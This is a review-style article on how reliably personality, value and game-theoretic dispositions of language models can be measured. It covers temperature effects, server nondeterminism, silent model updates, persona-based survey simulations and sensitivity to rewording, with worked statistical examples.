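# Test-retest reliability and cross-situation consistency of language-model dispositions

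## What a disposition is and how its measurement is judged

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. They answer questions, write software and, increasingly, act as agents that deal with people and other programs. Psychologists and computer scientists give these models personality inventories, value questionnaires, risk tasks and economic games, many of them designed for people. They often interpret the answers as signs of lasting traits, such as agreeableness or caution with money. Whether the answers justify that interpretation is a question about measurement, and it matters in practice to anyone who has to deal with an agent.

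In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an agent has played this game fifty times and cooperated every time. What should a stranger who knows only this record expect from the agent in a business deal?

After fifty rounds of cooperation, round fifty-one will most likely bring more cooperation. But dealings with a stranger probably involve different stakes and a different kind of partner, and the record predicts behavior there only to the extent that it reflects an underlying tendency to cooperate.

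A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Philosophers write this as "disposed to M when C", where M is the act and C is the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the example of a fragile glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck and stays fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Behaviour can also be a misleading sign of a disposition. A well-packed glass survives a blow because the packing masks its fragility. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if someone who hates the sound of styrofoam tears it apart whenever anyone strikes it, it breaks when struck, as a fragile thing would. A dead wire can be attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live before contact, so anyone who tests the wire finds it live.

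Several kinds of agent could have produced the clean record of fifty cooperative acts. The agent may cooperate with everybody. It may copy its partner's last move and have met fifty cooperative partners. That would be a conditional disposition, a stable rule of the form "in situation A do X, in situation B do Y", of a kind psychologists also report in people. The operator may have instructed it to cooperate, and could have got it to defect just as easily. Or the scenario may have been so plainly a textbook game that the agent gave the textbook answer, when it would have acted differently if the same payoffs had been presented as a dispute over an invoice. How much the stranger should infer from the record depends partly on how likely each kind of agent was to begin with.

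Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, suits language models fairly well because it allows for degrees. On this account, an object is disposed to M in C if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where a case is a scenario specific enough to settle everything that bears on the outcome. One agent is then more cooperative than another if it would cooperate in a larger share of the cases. The encyclopedia entry treats deciding which cases count, and how much each should weigh, as a serious difficulty. Anyone testing a model faces the same difficulty. Fifty repetitions of one game show how much the outcome varies by chance, but they cover only a small part of the possible cases. A trait, such as cooperativeness in the ordinary sense, is a broader disposition that holds across many situations and differs between individuals.

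### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token it knows, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text and the process starts again. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token is

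pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

If a model must answer "cooperate" or "defect" and its score for "cooperate" is 2 points higher, it cooperates 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5, and 73% at 2. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the token with the higher score, so it would cooperate every time even if the lead were only a hundredth of a point. Cooperating every time at temperature 0 therefore shows only that "cooperate" scored higher on that exact prompt, not by how much.

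A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to changes in server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which changes with the load, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which may change the model's choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Companies also update models without announcing it. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin, in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), regards these updates as a greater threat to reproducibility.

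Experimenters can no longer set the temperature on some of the strongest current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. So nobody can repeat an older temperature-0 study on these models with the same settings, and the only way to learn how much their answers vary is to ask many times. Losing the temperature setting may not matter much, since Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of the field, that the setting with the highest test-retest agreement may be the least representative of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

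The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text by an enormous number of writers, and it can continue in many of their voices. Further training then rewards some kinds of answer over others, often based on human raters' preferences, and this gives the default assistant its even, obliging manner. Lin notes that such training can also bias models towards agreeing and towards socially desirable answers. A chat model that fills in a personality questionnaire without further instructions therefore answers in a voice its developer has shaped. The company or person who deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, which can change the voice again.

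A model by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next, but within a session its input contains the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Fifty rounds played in one conversation are therefore a different kind of evidence from fifty runs, where each run is a fresh administration with no memory of earlier ones. If the first move was close to a coin toss, the other forty-nine may follow from it, because the most likely continuation of a cooperative transcript is more cooperation. Lin describes this kind of consistency as a property of the discourse and does not count it as evidence of an underlying construct.

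To keep runs separate, Lin recommends the programming interface over the chat website, because the website may add remembered facts or a user's custom instructions without the experimenter noticing. Some research software also stores replies and returns the stored text when a question is repeated, which makes the model look perfectly stable even though it answered only once.

### Scores, error and reliability

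Psychologists have long had a simple model for scores that wobble:

score = lasting part + error.

The lasting part belongs to the subject and comes back every time. The error is new on each occasion and averages out to zero. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the scores across a group of subjects is the variance of the lasting parts plus the variance of the error, and reliability is the first as a share of the total:

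reliability = Var(lasting) / (Var(lasting) + Var(error)).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates this ratio from repeated scores, either for a single score or for the average of several. Averaging k scores divides the error variance by k and leaves the lasting part unchanged, so the reliability of the average is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), where ICC is the single-score value.

The ICC for a single assessment can be much lower than the ICC for the average of several. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well personality scores hold up when the context changes, reports an ICC of 0.67 for a single assessment of GPT-4o-mini and 0.91 for the average, which is the rise the formula gives for about five assessments. Prompts that put the models into various situations lowered the single-score ICC from 0.67 to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.87 to 0.79 for Claude and from 0.96 to 0.86 for Gemini.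 Papers tend to look better when they quote the average, and it is the right figure for a researcher who wants a model's typical score. The single-score figure is the right one for the stranger with one deal to make, who will get only one draw from the model.

Reliability depends on how much subjects differ from one another as well as on how steady each one is. If their steadiness stays the same but the differences between them shrink, the ratio falls toward zero. The invented scores below are for ten models taking the same five-point test twice, in three groups.

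| Model | Group A, run 1 | Group A, run 2 | Group B, run 1 | Group B, run 2 | Group C, run 1 | Group C, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
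| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| **Reliability (ICC, one score)** | **undefined** | | **0** | | **0.93** | |

All ten models in group A give the same answer as one another in both runs. Their answers are perfectly stable, but reliability is undefined because its ratio is zero divided by zero. In group B, no model moves by more than a tenth of a point, but scores in the first run don't predict scores in the second, so the reliability is zero. Each model in group C moves by 0.4, four times the largest change in group B, but the test is highly reliable because the models differ from one another by much more than 0.4.

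This matters for language models because training pushes many of them towards similar answers. A low reliability figure may mean that the models' answers are inconsistent, or only that the models are alike, and a reader needs the spread of scores within and between models to tell which. In group A, the stranger could predict any model's next answer to this test perfectly, but the test cannot help in choosing between models.

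High reliability also does not show that a test measures what it is named for. The lasting part of a score includes any bias that recurs each time. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time and reveals little about the water. But a test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a personality score with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most about 0.63 with later behaviour, even if the researcher measures the behaviour without error.

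Several kinds of stability go by similar names. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores when the same test is repeated. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between scores from differently worded versions of the same test. Internal consistency is how strongly the items of one test correlate with one another, and researchers often report it as Cronbach's alpha. Cross-situation consistency is how well the differences between individuals persist when the situation changes. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts behaviour outside the test. A model can have very high test-retest reliability but poor cross-situation consistency and predictive validity, and the stranger's question is mostly about those last two.

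### Who the respondent is

When a person fills in a questionnaire, the respondent is clear, but a language model's answers could be attributed to at least three different respondents. What counts as a retest depends on which one researchers choose.

If the respondent is the set of weights, the numbers fixed by training, then a retest has to use the same version of the model, and each system prompt is a different situation. A disposition of the weights should still be detectable when the system prompt changes. If the respondent is the weights together with a particular system prompt, which is what most users interact with, then a retest keeps the prompt word for word, and a model with a different prompt counts as a different respondent. If the respondent is a role that the experimenter assigns to the model, such as a retired nurse with conservative views, then a retest assigns the same role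 and repeats the questions.

The same data can look stable or unstable depending on whether a study treats each role or the model's weights as the respondent. Suppose a model is always timid when told to play a timid clerk and always bold when told to play a bold trader. The two roles are highly reliable as separate respondents, but the weights as a single respondent have almost no fixed level of boldness. High reliability across roles shows that the model is skilled at keeping its characters distinct, but not whether it has a character when nobody assigns it one.

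*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) makes this separation explicit for GPT-5-mini by splitting the variation in answers into stable differences between personas and the variation that appears when one persona answers the same questions again. It examines whether the second kind is comparable to the individual differences among human respondents. The persona description predicted most of the variation in the model's answers, leaving only a small remainder. Similarly, the "subjects" of an ICC computed within a single system, as in *PTCBENCH*, must be things scored inside that system, so the ICC does not describe lasting differences between, say, GPT-4o-mini and Claude.

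A related mistake is to treat many answers from one model as answers from many people. Lin describes a study that analyses 1,000 completions at temperature 1.0 as 1,000 independent participants. If all the completions answer the same prompt, they share a single lasting part and differ only by error. They can be used to estimate that model's average very precisely, but they contain none of the differences between individuals that a reliability coefficient requires.

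Human retest figures also include the effects of time, because people's moods and circumstances, and perhaps the people themselves, change in the weeks between tests. The Big Five Inventory-2, a well-regarded personality questionnaire, has a retest reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks, according to figures that Lin cites. Two fresh runs of an unchanged model aren't separated by changes of this kind. According to Lin's workflow, retesting a model without memory measures the variance of its responses to a given input, whereas retesting people usually assesses the stability of a trait over time.

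*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) drops the term test-retest for this reason. Its respondents are 500 simulated people, each represented by a saved set of numbers, and the repetition changes only the random draw of the answers. Across four configurations at temperature 1.0, the average correlation between draws was between 0.63 and 0.69, close to the lower end of the 0.65 to 0.85 range that the paper gives for short human questionnaires. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that the simulation reproduces human retest reliability. That caution seems right, because a lower temperature would probably have raised the correlation, and people have no comparable setting.

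It makes most sense for the stranger to treat the deployed agent as the respondent, including its weights, system prompt and any memory the operator has given it. If the operator has rewritten the system prompt since the fiftieth game, part of the respondent has changed, and the old record may no longer describe the agent.

### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from a few instruments. In Big Five inventories, respondents rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, usually on a five-point scale, and the ratings are added up into scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In value questionnaires, they rate how much things like security, tradition or achievement matter to them, and in risk surveys, how willing they are to take chances. All of these rely on self-reports, meaning a model's answers to questions about itself. Lin points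 out that items from the well-known inventories appear word for word in text collected from the web, so a model may be repeating a familiar association.

Other instruments use choices. A lottery task might offer a sure 40 dollars or a 50% chance of 100 dollars. It is meant to measure whether the model seeks or avoids risk, but a model may take the gamble only because it calculated that the expected value is 50 dollars. The prisoner's dilemma tests cooperation. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, commonly by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. Researchers often treat these choices as behaviour and contrast them with self-reports, though in many studies the model only writes what it would do and no money changes hands.

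## Repeating the same test on the same model

The most basic check on any of these tests is to give it twice. Researchers use "retest" for at least three procedures, and a good result in one is only weak evidence of a good result in the others.

The quickest way to repeat a test is resampling, which means sending the same prompt to the same model again a minute later. The weights and the question haven't changed, so any difference in the answers comes from the random draw of tokens and some small effects of the server. A researcher can also repeat the test weeks later on a model that still has the same name. The provider may have changed something by then, and the comparison picks up that change along with the noise. Or the researcher can test the next version in the series, which has new weights and is therefore a different model, even if it shares most of its name with the old one.

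Retesting people after several weeks is most like retesting the same named model at a later date, because the respondent may have changed in the meantime. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), 2,058 people answered the same 49 questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.61 after subtracting each question's average. Under the paper's model of how people respond, about 39% of the variation around the average did not last. Some of that variation probably came from careless answers and some from real changes of mind, but two measurements aren't enough to separate them.

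People change a little all the time, but a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them. The model may then behave quite differently overnight, so eight weeks of stable results are weak evidence about the ninth if the provider ships an update that week. The interval between tests of a model is therefore better measured in updates than in weeks, which are the useful measure for people.

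Resampling involves none of this and measures only noise, which is why Milano and Marocco, in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, use the term "generative stability" for their simulated people. On each of two questionnaires, their two underlying models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, had the same average stability, while individual traits ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. They suggest that, at a fixed temperature, stability depends more on the questionnaire than on the model, although two small models are weak evidence for this.

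### What temperature does to agreement

Suppose an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma at temperature 1 cooperates 55% of the time and otherwise defects. Two runs will make the same choice with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, barely more than the 0.5 for two fair coin flips. If the agent cooperates 95% of the time, that probability rises to 0.905.

Lowering the temperature increases the favoured answer's lead. A 55/45 split means the score for "cooperate" is about 0.2 points higher, since ln(55/45) ≈ 0.2. Dividing by a temperature of 0.2 turns this into a lead of about 1 point, so the agent now cooperates 73% of the time. The table shows the results for both agents.

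| Temperature | 55/45 agent: cooperates | 55/45 agent: two runs agree | 95/5 agent: cooperates | 95/5 agent: two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50.5% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 60.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 79.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 0 both agents always cooperate, so repeating the test can't distinguish them. But if their operators run them at temperature 1, the 55/45 agent will defect in nearly half of its games. Its choice at temperature 0 is also much easier to reverse. It will defect if something in the prompt raises the score for "defect" by more than 0.2 points relative to "cooperate", while the 95/5 agent needs a shift of more than 2.9 points.

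Some providers return the probabilities along with the answer, so a single query shows the difference. With other providers, the tester has to sample repeatedly at the temperature the agent will actually use. Ten runs at temperature 1 are usually enough to distinguish these two agents, because the 95/5 agent has a 60% chance of cooperating ten times in a row and the 55/45 agent has about a 1 in 400 chance. Estimating the rate precisely takes more runs. For a choice near 50/50, a hundred runs give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and four hundred give about 5. Lin suggests running a questionnaire 5 to 100 times, depending on how much the answers vary, or until the 95% confidence interval for the mean is narrow enough, such as 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale.

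High agreement isn't always desirable, either. Milano and Marocco searched for the temperature at which their simulated people's answers had the same averages and spread as real people's. The best values averaged between 1.12 and 1.20, and 1.20 was the highest they tried. Lowering the temperature would have made the simulated answers more repeatable but less like real people's, because at lower temperatures they bunched up on a few options more than human answers do.

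### Why temperature 0 still varies on a server

Rounding combined with parallel processing can't be the whole explanation for why answers vary at temperature 0, though people commonly blame it. They reason that many processors work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, which affects how the sums round. Thinking Machines tested this by multiplying the same two large tables of numbers on a graphics processor a thousand times, and every result was identical to the last bit.

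The batch size varies with other people's use of the server, which a user who sends the same prompt twice cannot control. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates this variation from the randomness of sampling because the two have different remedies. Fixing the random seed makes the sampling draws repeat, but it doesn't prevent changes in batch size from altering the arithmetic.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) likewise traces changed answers to rounding at near-ties. This can happen at only one point when a model answers a personality item with a single digit, but at thousands of points when it writes a long chain of reasoning first, and everything after the first change can differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, and found that the number and type of graphics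 processors affected the results, as did the batch size. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, reported in lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. After the engineers rewrote the calculation so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

Sending requests one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because servers often store the processed form of a recent prompt and reuse it when the prompt is repeated. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse could change the output even when every request was sent alone and in a fixed order. Reuse changes how many tokens the server computes in one pass, which changes the rounding. Lin's workflow treats reuse as harmless for reliability testing because the model still generates a new reply, which is true, but the calculation behind that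 reply may differ slightly.

Providers could offer exact repeatability, but it would slow their servers. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling ten ordinary requests at 845 tokens a second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use a slower calculation, and the total fell to about 415. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why repeatable serving is largely confined to debugging and verification.

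These variations are a minor problem for testing dispositions. They rarely matter when the model has a clear preference, and when it doesn't, they reveal a near-tie that temperature 0 would otherwise hide. But researchers who set the temperature to 0 still need to run the retest.

### Retests with simulated people

Several recent studies have measured repeat agreement directly. Most ask a model to play many different people and check whether each simulated person gives the same answer when asked again.

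Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the profiles of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. Each profile listed age, sex, education, income, religion and party. The models predicted how strongly each person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence they had in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, on a three-point scale. Huang and Lee asked each question ten times at temperature 0.2, in separate calls with no system prompt. The table gives the reliability of a single run.

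| Model | Vaccine safety, ICC | Federal oversight, ICC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An ICC compares the noise with the differences between the simulated people. GPT-5.4-mini looks far less steady than the other two models at least partly because it hardly distinguished between those people. On vaccine safety, it put all 340 in one of the two "agree" categories.

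A rough calculation separates the noise from the spread. If the variance of the real people's answers on vaccine safety is set to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's answers had a variance of about 0.27. Its ICC of 0.60 means that 40% of this, or 0.11, was noise. Claude's answers had a variance of 1.64, of which about 3%, or 0.05, was noise. So GPT-5.4-mini was about twice as noisy as Claude, a much smaller difference than the one between 40% and 3%. If its simulated people's answers had varied as much as Claude's, with the same amount of noise, its ICC would have been about 0.94.

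Some of the wide spread in Claude's predictions was also error. It predicted that 34% of these people would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. Claude exaggerated the differences between people, which raised its ICC.

Consistent predictions were not necessarily accurate. Huang and Lee used weighted kappa to measure how well the predictions matched the real answers. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large misses more heavily than small ones. The language models scored between 0.14 and 0.43. On vaccine safety, Gemini 3 Flash had an ICC of 0.98 but a weighted kappa of only about 0.23. A simple statistical model using the same six facts about each person scored 0.34 on vaccine safety and 0.48 on federal oversight. It scored higher than every language model on both questions, though two of the six gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

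These ICCs also leave out the model's own lean, which is closer to a disposition of the model than anything the ICC measures. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions on vaccine safety were on average 0.67 points too far towards agreement. A lean that all the simulated people share doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't affect the ICC.

*Answering the persona, not the person* includes a larger retest, in which GPT-5-mini, at its fixed temperature of 1, answered 15 European Social Survey questions three times for each of 1,000 simulated people. The average ICC was 0.825. Two answers to the same question from the same simulated person were identical 70.5% of the time, and all three were identical 57.9% of the time.

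A study that reports only exact agreement or only reliability can make the same model look steady or erratic, because the two can differ widely on individual questions. On interest in politics, pairs of answers matched 92.1% of the time, the highest figure of the fifteen questions, but the ICC was the lowest, at 0.645. In the main study, the model had described 88.6% of its simulated people as "quite interested", so its answers usually matched regardless of which person it was simulating. On personal responsibility for climate change, pairs matched only 62.2% of the time, but the ICC was the highest, at 0.947. That question has an eleven-point scale, so an answer could move from 7 to 8 and still clearly distinguish one simulated person from another.

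The respondents in both of these studies are roles. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) comes closer to a retest of models as individuals, because its respondents are 50 different models. Three questionnaire items appeared twice with identical prompts. The models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of cases (the match with the GPT-5-mini figure is a coincidence), and the correlation between the two answers was 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same answer scale. When the researchers averaged all 35 for each model, the correlation between the two administrations was 0.915. Averaging over dozens of items therefore gives a good measure of how a model differs from other models, whereas a single answer to one item gives a poor one. The correlation doesn't show whether the lasting difference is one of personality or only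 a habit of choosing high numbers.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

The rise from 0.55 to 0.915 comes from averaging over items, and averaging over runs works in much the same way. The reliability of an average of k runs follows the Spearman-Brown formula, k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one run. Most of the gain comes early. Starting from GPT-4o-mini's 0.67 in *PTCBENCH*, two runs already reach 0.80, five reach 0.91, ten reach 0.95, and fifty reach 0.99. Turned around, the formula says how many runs a researcher needs for a given target R:

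k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R)).

To reach 0.90, a test with a single-run reliability of 0.60 needs six runs, and one with 0.825 needs two.

The formula assumes that noise is independent across runs. Ten answers in one conversation break this assumption because the earlier answers are in the model's context and can affect the later ones. Ten identical answers generated at temperature 0 also break it, because the last nine add no information to the first.

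Averaging removes only what changes from run to run. If a model tends to choose whichever option comes first, and the same option comes first in all fifty runs, averaging doesn't remove that tendency, and the formula counts it as part of the lasting score. The same is true of any effect of the exact wording. To average out these effects, a researcher has to vary the order and wording between runs.

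Running the model repeatedly on the same profile and averaging its answers gives a better estimate of its typical answer for that profile, but doesn't reproduce the variety of people who might share it. The variation among GPT-5-mini's repeated answers was only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles left unexplained.

Repeating a test many times doesn't help someone who will deal with the agent only once. Four hundred runs can establish that an agent cooperates 55% of the time, give or take 5 points, but the agent will still defect in about 45% of its games. Taking the most common answer instead of the average hides this variation completely, because with enough runs the most common answer of a 55/45 agent is nearly always "cooperate". Huang and Lee used the most common answer in their main analysis, but they also checked that their main results held up with single runs.

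The spread is therefore worth reporting along with the average. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) goes further and proposes defining a model's trait as the whole distribution of its scores. Some of the models it tested varied much more between runs than others. GPT-4o's conscientiousness score had a variance of 1.4, a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, while one neuroticism score of the small model Llama 3.1 8B had a variance of 14.6, or about 3.8 points. These scores are for different traits on different versions of the questionnaire, so the comparison is loose. Still, two models with the same average and such different spreads would be very different to deal with.

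### The same name at a later date

Early evidence on whether models' scores stay stable over time was mixed. Jen-tse Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave the Big Five Inventory to several models under 2,500 combinations of settings each and judged the answers satisfactorily reliable. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo every two weeks for about four months. Lin's review of the field reports that its scores stayed stable, even though the period spanned two versions of the model. Prompts that assigned a character could change the scores in Huang's study, so the stability was in how the model answered by default. Lin also reports that in work by Bodroža and colleagues, stability over time varied substantially between models, questionnaires and traits.

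In 2023, however, Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented changes over time in the behaviour of hosted language models. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites their work among several studies that found such changes, often with no notice to users. All of this evidence concerns models that are now several generations old. It shows that a hosted model can stay steady for months or change without warning, but not how often either happens today.

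*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides the best recent evidence on how often models served through APIs change. The researchers asked each model for a single token and recorded the probabilities behind it, which are a more sensitive sign of change than the token itself. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method based on exam questions. The researchers checked 189 access points from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were "pervasive", whether or not the model's weights were public. They detected nine changes across 14 access points at one provider, Fireworks, a rate of 2.2 per access point per year.

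A change in a model's output probabilities does not necessarily change its personality score. If the probability of "cooperate" drops from 95% to 94%, the method may detect the change, but the agent's partners will never notice it. The study therefore shows that hosted models change often, but not how much their dispositions change.

Providers can change a model service in many ways. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, storing the weights at lower precision, replacing the model with one trained to imitate it, and editing the system prompt. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds new safety policies and new serving software, all behind an unchanged address. All of these changes can affect the output, even those that leave the weights alone. A dated model name doesn't guarantee that the configuration stays the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm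 for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses the case where the provider treats gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the same model throughout, although the configuration behind the name has drifted. Some services return a code that helps users notice changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions OpenAI's "system fingerprint", which comes with a warning that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time.

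Researchers who repeat a study after some weeks therefore have to work out whether any change comes from a model update or ordinary noise. Huang and Lee repeated two of their prompts after one to two months. The match with individual people's answers barely changed, with no weighted kappa moving by more than 0.043. However, the overall distribution of predicted answers on vaccine safety moved closer to the real distribution for GPT-5.4-mini and further from it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gain in kappa from one prompt change also roughly doubled for GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.057 to 0.125. Huang and Lee say they can't tell whether the providers had updated the models or the runs simply varied.

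*Answering the persona, not the person* checks for drift by comparing a delayed retest with back-to-back repetitions. The researchers asked a dated version of GPT-5-mini the same questions again about a week after the main study, and the answers matched 69.9% of the time. Back-to-back repetitions had matched 70.5% of the time, so nearly all of the disagreement after a week was ordinary noise rather than drift. The average answer had moved by only 0.023 of a human standard deviation. A week is a short interval, but the method would work equally well over a year. Other studies could easily copy it, though few collect the same-day retest needed as a baseline.

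There is no reason to expect such a match with a successor version, since companies usually intend a new model to behave differently. Lin writes that reliability evidence "expires with each new version". That is a sound default, because later generations of models have in some cases cooperated at quite different rates from earlier ones. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores were steady across two versions, which shows that a disposition can sometimes survive an update. If the operator of the agent with fifty cooperative games has since moved it to a new model, the stranger should treat the record as evidence about the old model and not assume the new one will behave the same way.

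## Changing the wording, the order and the language of the questions

In a retest, a model gets exactly the same text twice. The stranger proposing a deal will word it differently, so the record of fifty games is useful only if the agent's choices stay the same under ordinary changes of wording. Researchers check this with parallel forms, which are differently worded versions of the same test.

Strictly, two forms of a test are parallel if the lasting part of each respondent's score is the same on both, and the errors have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then the reliability of either form. Real forms only approximate this, but comparing them reveals any part of the score that depends on the exact wording, which a retest with the same form can't.

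Changing a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers, even when the model answers each version consistently. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, gave four small models a 40-item value questionnaire with six answer options and asked every item ten times. Mistral-7B had perfect test-retest agreement, giving the same answer all ten times to every item, including when the researchers paraphrased the items, added spelling mistakes or altered the answer options. But its answers to the altered items matched its original answers only 20.51% of the time, close to the 17% expected from picking at random among six options.

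### When a rewording is still the same question

When a model answers two wordings differently, that counts as inconsistency only if both wordings express the same question. A workable rule is that they do if a respondent who understands both has no reason to answer them differently.

Reordering a questionnaire leaves its items unchanged, but it can change the context in which the model answers them. If all the items go into one conversation, the model's input for "Tends to be lazy" includes its answers to the earlier items, so a new order changes that input. Order has no effect when each item goes to the model in a separate session.

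Synonyms are usually treated as equivalent wordings, but few are exact. "Is talkative" and "is chatty" describe the same habit, but "chatty" is a little less flattering. A model that leans towards socially desirable answers could therefore agree with the first and not the second without contradicting itself.

A polite preamble such as "thank you for taking part" contains nothing about the trait, so it should not change the answer. An equally short preamble, "This is part of a safety audit", reveals who is asking and why, and a respondent could reasonably be more careful with an auditor. A good translation keeps the item's meaning, but the choice of language also hints at who is asking and which manners apply, so translation is a borderline case. The evidence on it appears below.

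The rule can look too strict when two versions are logically equivalent but stress different things. A treatment that saves 70 of 100 patients also loses 30, so a respondent who only calculated would judge both descriptions alike. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared gain and loss versions of the same odds in seven models. All seven models' answers shifted between the two versions by much more than they varied between repeated runs of one version. Rewriting the scenarios in a conversational style left the average gap between the gain and loss versions unchanged at 0.363. Under the rule, both changes leave the question the same, but the models passed only the second test. Describing a model as "sensitive to wording" is therefore not very informative without specifying which changes affect its answers.

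### Shuffled and paraphrased questionnaires

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, ran one of the largest tests of this kind, which they call PERSIST. They used two questionnaires made for people: the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated one statement at a time from 1 to 5 and replied with a single digit. The researchers shuffled the items into 250 different orders and had a language model write 100 paraphrases of each item, which two of the researchers checked and improved. They also varied the assigned persona and whether the model could see its earlier answers. They ran most tests at temperature 0, so that differences in the answers would come from changes in the input and not from random sampling. They collected more than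 two million responses.

Tosato and colleagues report 25 open-source models in the abstract of the published version (AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026), but their methods section lists 29 models, including two closed Claude models. The list comes to 25 without the Claude models and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which took part only in the test of reasoning. The results on paraphrasing and conversation history cover 23 models.

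Their main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to each item across runs, averaged over the 71 items. The table shows what changed it.

| Change | Effect on the spread of answers to an item |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Smaller |
| Paraphrasing, compared with shuffling alone | No clear change in 19 models under 50 billion parameters; larger in 4 bigger ones |
| Earlier answers visible | Larger in the 19 smaller models; smaller in the 4 bigger ones |
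| Buddhist monk or teacher persona | Smaller |
| Antisocial persona | No clear change |
| Schizophrenia persona | Larger |
| Items adapted to language models | No clear change |
| Reasoning before answering | Larger |

Larger models, meaning those with more parameters (essentially weights), also described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic and manipulative, often beyond the range typical of people. Tosato and colleagues note that these extreme scores may partly explain the models' steadiness, because an answer already at the end of the scale can move in only one direction.

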